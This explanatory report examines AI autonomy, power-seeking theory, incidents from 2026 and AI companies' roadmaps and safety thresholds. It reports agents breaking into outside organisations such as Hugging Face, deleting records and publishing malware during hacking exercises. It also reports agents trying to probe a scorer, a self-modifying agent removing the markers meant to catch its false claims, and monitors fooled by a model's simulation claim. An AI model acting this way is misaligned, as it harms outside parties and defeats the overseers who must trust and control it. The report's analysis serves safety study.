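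The list includes self-improvement and avoiding interruption. If the argument is right, a capable system with an assigned goal has some reason to acquire autonomy and modify itself, even if its makers asked for neither. But it also has a reason to keep its final goal, since a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) surveys the research and notes that empirical evidence is limited. He argues that instrumental goals follow from giving a system any end to pursue over a long period, so people should expect to manage them rather than eliminate them. That seems right, but it leaves open how strong these goals will be in a particular system.

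The best-known formal result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple illustration, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other places and stay there. Each of the four end points has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, and nothing else affects the agent's reward. Each end point is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times out of four. With 99 places beyond the junction, avoiding shutdown is optimal 99 times out of 100.

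The theorem extends this beyond random draws. It assumes that

- the world has a finite number of states, and the agent knows how they connect and which one it is in;
- rewards depend on the states;
- the agent follows the best possible policy for its reward;
- the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

If we shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. "Power" here means the ability to achieve many different goals, so the result does not assume that the agent enjoys control.

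The main criticism is that the theorem counts possible rewards, but developers don't choose rewards at random, and training doesn't produce perfect policies. A developer can reward an agent highly for shutting down on request, and the theorem doesn't predict that this agent will resist. Turner himself later argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that a trained system need not pursue its reward at all. The theorem is good evidence that keeping options open is useful for most goals, but much weaker evidence about how a language model will behave in practice.

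### Danger from combinations

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
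| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and her colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, industry surveys and product pages, and assessed how each level of autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brings benefits and risks. For safety, security and privacy, they find that the risk simply rises. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own code can get around such limits in ways the developers didn't foresee.

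The top level is awkward to apply. By the table, an ordinary coding assistant that writes and runs a short script is fully autonomous. Elsewhere the paper reserves the term for systems that run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", so the classification depends on what the system is permitted to do. Code that runs in a sealed environment is much less concerning than the same code with access to a company's servers. The analysis is also based on reasoning about possible harms rather than on counts of actual ones.

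Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He says this combination makes people effective, and software that had it could replace them wholesale. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A capable general model that only answers questions is passive. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much harm. He argues that people can manage each of these systems because each lacks at least one of the three properties.

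Under his policy, a developer whose system combined all three would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can reliably control it. This would give them a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three.

Aguirre offers the overlap as a judgment, without a formula or data. One reading is that the three properties multiply rather than add, so cutting autonomy to a tenth would cut the danger to a tenth, however intelligent the system was. That would make autonomy an attractive property to limit, because a test of general intelligence has to measure the other two, generality and intelligence. But some serious dangers fall outside the overlap. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert AI for virology should probably face stricter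 rules even if it is narrow and passive, since a person could use it to do harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, was attacked in the largest known incident involving autonomous agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then took part in the attack and reached private data.

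OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises investigating the case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

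The attack grew out of that search. OpenAI wasn't using an automatic scorer that read the records of the agents' work, but the agents thought it was, and that the scorer would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They therefore wanted to find out how it worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for around 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours, and could have received full marks by submitting them.

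Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Such reservations rarely changed what the agents did, however. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered telling a person about the misconduct, but none did. One noted that there was no user to notify.

The benchmark's design clearly contributed. It set impossible tasks, let many agents run for days, and apparently gave them no obvious way to return a task. Still, its instructions allowed agents to use only the intended flaw, and an employee with an impossible assignment and no manager present would not normally break into another company.

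The episode offers unusually direct evidence on instrumental goals. The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. The evidence for self-preservation was weaker. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or make their tasks impossible to complete, so that others could learn about the scorer. Other agents sometimes pressed them to volunteer.

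This willingness to help "peers" is also the closest thing in this case to a goal the agents set themselves. Nobody had asked them to serve a collective, and some wrote that doing so wouldn't help their own task. But there are more ordinary explanations. Some of the agents that volunteered believed they had already lost any chance of a good score. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations. Some agents may also have treated messages from others as instructions. And the collective's purpose was to pass the test that people had set.

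The investigation lasted six days, which limits what it could establish. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it made errors and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Their mandate also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

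### Anthropic's four cases

The incidents at Anthropic involved single agents. They occurred during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. A configuration error gave the model internet access, although its instructions stated that it had none. Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

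| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database |

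Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and instead blamed "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

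The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because it continued the attack on most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Researchers built the scenario to bring out this behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it would occur in normal use.

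Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour reliably. A developer that replaces human checks with AI ones may weaken its oversight even if the number of checks stays the same.

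Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It was assessing its own products, but it has given METR broad access for an independent investigation. Its account leaves out a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, although the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Such actions can therefore occur without a configuration error.

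### Systems that rewrite themselves

None of these agents changed its own weights, but the message board gave the OpenAI agents a shared memory. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the work. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A safety test of one isolated agent with the same weights would have missed this.

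The clearest example of deliberate self-modification with published numbers is the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in 2025. It starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent propose and write a change to its own code, tests the result on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

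The agents changed only their harness, not the language model inside it. People chose the benchmarks, and the agents ran in a sealed environment. This is self-modification, but it is far from a system that trains its own successor.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One version got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such false claims. This is a small, harmless example of a mechanism that worries safety researchers.

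Later that year, Wang, Piękos and colleagues improved the method in the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become, so their system chooses which agents to modify by estimating how well each agent's descendants will perform. It produced a coding agent that matched the best human-designed ones on a version of SWE-bench. Their aim was efficiency, but the finding also matters for safety. If an agent's score poorly predicts its descendants' abilities, a safety test of that agent probably predicts their behaviour poorly as well.

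The greater concern is AI that does the research behind the next model. Most of the evidence is about ability, as with the tests of research skill described earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument and had not found a case of runaway self-improvement.

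### Is autonomy really the problem?

According to Kagi News (2026), experts whom Reuters interviewed thought the incidents showed excessive persistence rather than a machine with a will of its own. One of them, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, said the worry was that systems could pursue assigned goals in unexpected ways. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither company's agents would have hacked anyone without prompting.

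This is probably the best description of what happened. It answers the claim that the agents rebelled well, but does little to answer the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't assume rebellion. The agents were trying to do well in a test, but that did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face. The distinction matters more for the remedy. If the problem is persistence, developers can do a lot by removing impossible tasks, stating limits clearly and rewarding agents for stopping. These measures would help less against a system with an aim of its own. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last.

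Others argue that misuse deserves more attention than autonomy. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse, where a person intends the harm and the AI may work as designed, from misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers didn't want. A criminal can do harm with a capable hacking tool even if the tool sets no goals of its own. Both companies had also switched off safeguards against hacking to measure what their models could do, while ordinary users get models with those safeguards on.

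But autonomy also makes misuse more dangerous, because an agent that can work unattended for a day lets one criminal do the work of several. Autonomy contributed to the accidents too. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a person who had to approve each action would have had many chances to notice that Opus 4.7 was attacking a real company.

Another possibility is that the present risk of catastrophe is low mainly because today's models aren't capable enough to cause one. That would be little reassurance about later models, since developers are working to improve the capabilities that today's models lack. Tests before release may also fail to show that the danger has grown. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents.

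### Which hazards have the best evidence?

| Hazard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy without effective checks | Real break-ins at several organisations | All occurred in hacking tests |
| Acquiring access and resources for an assigned goal | The Hugging Face attack | Agents readily gave up their own runs |
| Self-modification that outruns safety tests | An agent that disabled a check on itself | Small, sealed experiments with fixed weights |
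| Self-set final goals | Misgeneralised goals; agents helping "peers" | No clear case in the 2026 incidents |

Autonomy comes first because outsiders suffered harm and investigators could read what the agents had written while causing it. The evidence concerns mild autonomy under poor supervision. In every case, people still had the means to stop the agents permanently, and the Hugging Face attack subsided after many of the runs ended and the company shut out the rest.

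Self-set final goals come last by a wide margin. Investigators looked for unusual motives and mostly found agents trying too hard to finish the tasks they had been given. However, a hidden aim would be harder to find than a break-in, and the usual way to look for one is to read a model's stated reasoning. For Mythos 5, that reasoning poorly predicted what the model would do.

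## What do AI companies' roadmaps aim for?

Of the three properties, autonomy has the best-documented harms and is the one AI companies promise most openly. Their plans matter more than academic definitions because the companies have the money to build what they describe. A roadmap can be a charter, a list of levels, a target with a date or a chief executive's essay. Most companies have several, and these aren't always consistent.

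### OpenAI's charter and its five levels

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes autonomy part of the company's purpose. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the charter defines AGI as the "highly autonomous systems" quoted earlier. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

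The charter doesn't define "highly" autonomous. A system that prepares a company's accounts alone and then gives them to a manager to sign might qualify, and so might one that works without any supervision. The charter requires at least the first level of autonomy but doesn't rule out the second.

OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning autonomy. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in 2024, calls AGI "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats OpenAI's mission without defining AGI, and uses the word "autonomy" only for something OpenAI's users should have. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles as less about AGI and more about power.

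In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given its staff a scale of five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders told staff at the time that the company's systems were at the first level and close to the second. According to PYMNTS, an agent at the third level could spend several days acting on a user's behalf. The third level therefore requires autonomy, even though its name doesn't mention it.

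Axios pointed out that none of the five levels refers to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. The top level could still include it, because the published wording doesn't specify whether "the work of an organization" includes the board's work. Most of an organization's work consists of assigned tasks, but the board also decides what the organization is for. An AI that did the board's work too would set its own final aims. If people stayed on the board and the AI did everything below it, the AI would only have to be very good at pursuing the aims they set.

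### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI's newer targets concern AI research. In October 2025, Altman hosted a livestream about plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the latter as an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously.

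OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked.

OpenAI's intern still needs a good deal of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. The intern is therefore autonomous only in the mild sense.

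The automated researcher, due by March 2028, is more ambitious. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI describes it as working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements". These descriptions are compatible, because a system can choose research questions as subgoals within a goal that people set and supervise. A scientist at a drug company, for example, may choose which protein to study next while the company chooses the disease and her manager can still cancel the project.

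Even if the automated researcher never altered its own weights, it would still combine autonomy with the strong form of self-modification, because it would work on the methods that produce its successors. The Information has called AI that can do research to improve itself the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI's definition of AGI also mattered to its main investor, Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the original arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI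 clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to the AGI condition.

The phrase "highly autonomous" is too vague for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Neither company included it in its public announcements of the later agreements.

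A profit threshold requires none of the three properties. A billion customers who each brought in $20 of profit a year would generate $100 billion in five years, even if they all used a chatbot that only answers questions. Like Suleyman's test, the threshold also doesn't depend on how the system earned the money.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Several of Microsoft's rights still depended on the result:

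- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI.
- It kept its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Its access to confidential research methods ended when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Under its new agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so it would have lost less than before from a declaration that AGI had been reached. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently.

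In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The statement did not include the definition. Microsoft also published the statement, adding that the terms of October 2025 still applied.

Two months later, the condition apparently disappeared. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept a licence until 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Microsoft published the same terms. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. The Verge reached the same conclusion.

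Remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported that inference in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge. Under the 2025 agreement, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and could have ended Microsoft's revenue share, but by the time of the briefing Brockman could make the remark without either consequence.

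### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could use everything available to a person working at a computer. It could do tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, "asking for clarification as necessary". It would work perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and its makers could run millions of copies, separately or together.

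This definition requires autonomy, as OpenAI's charter does. It also includes handing a question back to a person, which the charter doesn't include and none of the benchmarks examined earlier rewards. Under the definition, someone else supplies the AI's tasks. The definition doesn't mention self-modification, but Anthropic now measures how much of the work of building its successors Claude has taken over.

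Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates Claude's role in the company's AI research and development in August 2026. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, the AI can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person only supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26% of this research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

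Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, which it sorted into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the 378 most specific kinds of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A model that overrates its own contribution could inflate the figure at both steps. If Anthropic used the same method in February, the same bias would have affected that figure too, so the steep rise is probably more reliable than the estimate itself.

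People supervise Anthropic's AI systems in the sense that they can step in, but software does nearly all the monitoring. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people read only the 50 or so most urgent, roughly one in 2,000.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it examined how AI was affecting the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

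### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to advance capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, arguing that investment in prevention was no longer enough (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he announced what Anthropic itself would do, describing two steps that bear directly on self-modification (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

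Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement.

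The other step is a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day waiting period almost laughably short. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six waiting periods would add 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of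 slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then push hard for such an agreement.

These criticisms are fair if the aim is to buy time. But the waiting period also adds a new step to a roadmap, between having a capable model and letting that model work on its successor. For two weeks, the company can study the model while people and older models continue the research. A longer wait would work the same way.

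### What Google DeepMind does with its own distinction

Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote the paper that rates a system's autonomy separately from its level of AGI. Google's products follow this distinction to some extent. Deep Research, a feature launched in 2024, shows the user a research plan to edit or approve before it starts. Project Mariner, an experimental agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before it bought anything. In both cases, Google chose the model's permissions separately from its capabilities.

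But the company does want its models to act. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, described the goal of turning Gemini into a "universal AI assistant" that understands a user's situation, plans, and acts on their behalf across devices. The user would still set Gemini's aims.

The same year, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms. A person supplies a problem and an automatic way to score solutions. Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the program keeps the promising versions and builds on them. AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models thus helped speed up the training of Gemini models, although the gain was small and engineers had chosen what to optimise.

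The company's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses the levels paper's definition of AGI, which covers systems, both agents and chatbots, that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan has two lines of defence. Training should give the model the goals its developers intend, and the software around the model should limit the damage if training fails, for example by monitoring the model and restricting its access.

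DeepMind still distinguishes capability from autonomy when it sets permissions, but it doesn't use that distinction as a reason to build AGI with little autonomy. Its safety plan prepares for systems that are both capable and autonomous.

### Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba

Microsoft began to describe a different goal soon after the October 2025 agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, proposed very capable systems that always serve people. He wants them to work within limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and contrasts them with unbounded, highly autonomous systems. This is quite a change from the money-making test he proposed earlier.

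In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the agents at Hugging Face had followed that last rule, they would have reported that their assignments were impossible. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft is evidence of what the company wants, not of how its models behave.

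Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's aim in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have an AI that helps them pursue goals they choose themselves, and contrasts this with rivals who want to automate all valuable work centrally. He also reports "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He calls this improvement slow but undeniable, and treats it as a sign that superintelligence is in sight.

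Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has the most explicit roadmap. At its Apsara conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final goal. In his three-stage roadmap, AI first learns from what people have written, then assists them by acting autonomously, using tools and writing programs, and finally improves itself and surpasses them.

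In Wu's third and last stage, an AI would gather its own data from the physical world instead of relying on human records. It would also build training systems, improve data processing and upgrade the design of its models. Each interaction would slightly adjust the model's weights. Wu expected the result to help cure diseases, discover materials and solve energy problems. His second stage is therefore autonomy, and his third is the strong form of self-modification.

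### Does any roadmap ask for self-set goals?

| Company | Autonomy | Self-set goals | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Highly autonomous systems" | Research questions only | AI that does AI research |
| Anthropic | Tasks lasting up to weeks | None; people assign tasks | Not in its definition, but a growing share of its research |
| Google DeepMind | An assistant that acts for its user | None; users set aims | AI that improves training algorithms |
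| Microsoft | Limited, and below human control | None; AI serves people | Not an aim in Suleyman's essay |
| Meta | An AI that helps with its user's goals | None; users set aims | Early signs, which Zuckerberg welcomes |
| Alibaba | Second of three stages | Not mentioned | Third of three stages |

None of the six companies says it aims to build AI that sets its own final goals, and several rule it out. OpenAI expects that a key long-term role for people "will be deciding what is worth doing", and in Anthropic's definition, people assign the tasks. Customers have a reason to prefer this arrangement, since few would pay for a system that might choose to work on something other than what they asked for.

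OpenAI's top level and Alibaba's last stage come closest. Wu's account doesn't specify who would choose the aims of a system that redesigns itself and learns from its own data. That omission matters more at the third stage than at the second, because the system's aims could drift with each round of changes.

Like the definitions examined earlier, the roadmaps often include autonomy but hardly ever include self-set goals. The two differ on self-modification. Most definitions that include it require only lasting learning, while OpenAI and Alibaba plan for AI that builds its own successors, and other companies already use AI for part of that work.

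### Targets that are also danger thresholds

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs when it reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of its main risk categories. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. In May, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

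Automated AI research appears in these frameworks as well as in the roadmaps.

| Company | Target or current use | Threshold in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research |
| OpenAI | "Highly autonomous systems" | Long-range autonomy, a subject of research with no threshold |
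| Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | An early-warning threshold for automated research |
| Google DeepMind | AI that improves AI training | Progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate; automation of any Google AI research team's work |

OpenAI's framework gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement: it works as a "superhuman research scientist", or it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. The framework's example is a drop from about 20 weeks to four.

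Whether the automated researcher planned for 2028 would cross that line depends on what "superhuman" means. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for the term and doesn't define the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A system that did the work of a good but ordinary researcher under supervision could meet the 2028 target and stay below Critical. But OpenAI could run thousands of copies at once, which might produce the fivefold acceleration even if no single copy was superhuman.

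According to the article, self-improvement was also the only one of OpenAI's main risk categories without an outside evaluator when it released GPT-5.5. Outside groups had tested the model's abilities in biology and cyberattack. A company that wants an automated researcher has a conflict of interest if it is also the only judge of whether it has built a dangerous one.

OpenAI has aimed for a capability close to the one at which Anthropic planned to add safeguards. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. A model that reached it would need stronger security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. OpenAI's goal for the following year was an "intern" that works under human direction, whereas Anthropic's threshold required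 full automation.

A model would cross a higher threshold in the 2025 policy by causing two years' worth of average progress in a single year. Progress was measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and now publishes regular risk reports. In August 2026 it reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning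 threshold already. People with access to the same confidential data can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes the threshold less useful as a signal to stop.

The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds a hazard that matches none of the company's targets. It tracks whether a model can reason about its own situation and act stealthily well enough to undermine human control. Microsoft's framework also tracks advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it set no threshold for the self-improvement that Zuckerberg welcomed a few months later.

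OpenAI has announced that one model, Astra, both made progress towards AGI and reached a danger threshold. In August the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattack for its next model. When it released Astra in September, Astra became the first model it had put in that category. Autonomy is part of what makes the capability Critical, because the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that models that do more autonomously have to be more trustworthy, and that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra to stay within what a user intended.

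### Why pursue a dangerous capability?

A company can aim for something and also list it as a hazard without contradicting itself, just as a chemical company may plan to make chlorine and have strict rules for storing it. OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from capabilities that it tracks as risks.

OpenAI's main argument for automating AI research is that an automated researcher can also work on safety. It believes alignment is hard enough that people will need AI's help to make fast progress on it. More capable systems could also help defend computers and infrastructure against attack, and cheaper research would lower the cost of AI for everyone. OpenAI says these are reasons to develop useful research tools, but they don't make rapid self-improvement desirable in itself. It concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

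Automation helps safety less if it speeds up everything equally. Suppose developers need a year of alignment research before they can safely train the next model, and that model would otherwise be a year away. If automation makes both kinds of work twelve times faster, both take a month. Safety research has kept pace, but people have one month instead of twelve to read the results, argue about them and decide whether to go ahead. The argument that automation helps safety is much stronger if a company uses its automated researchers mostly for safety, or delays using them on capabilities, as Anthropic does in a small way with its 14-day wait.

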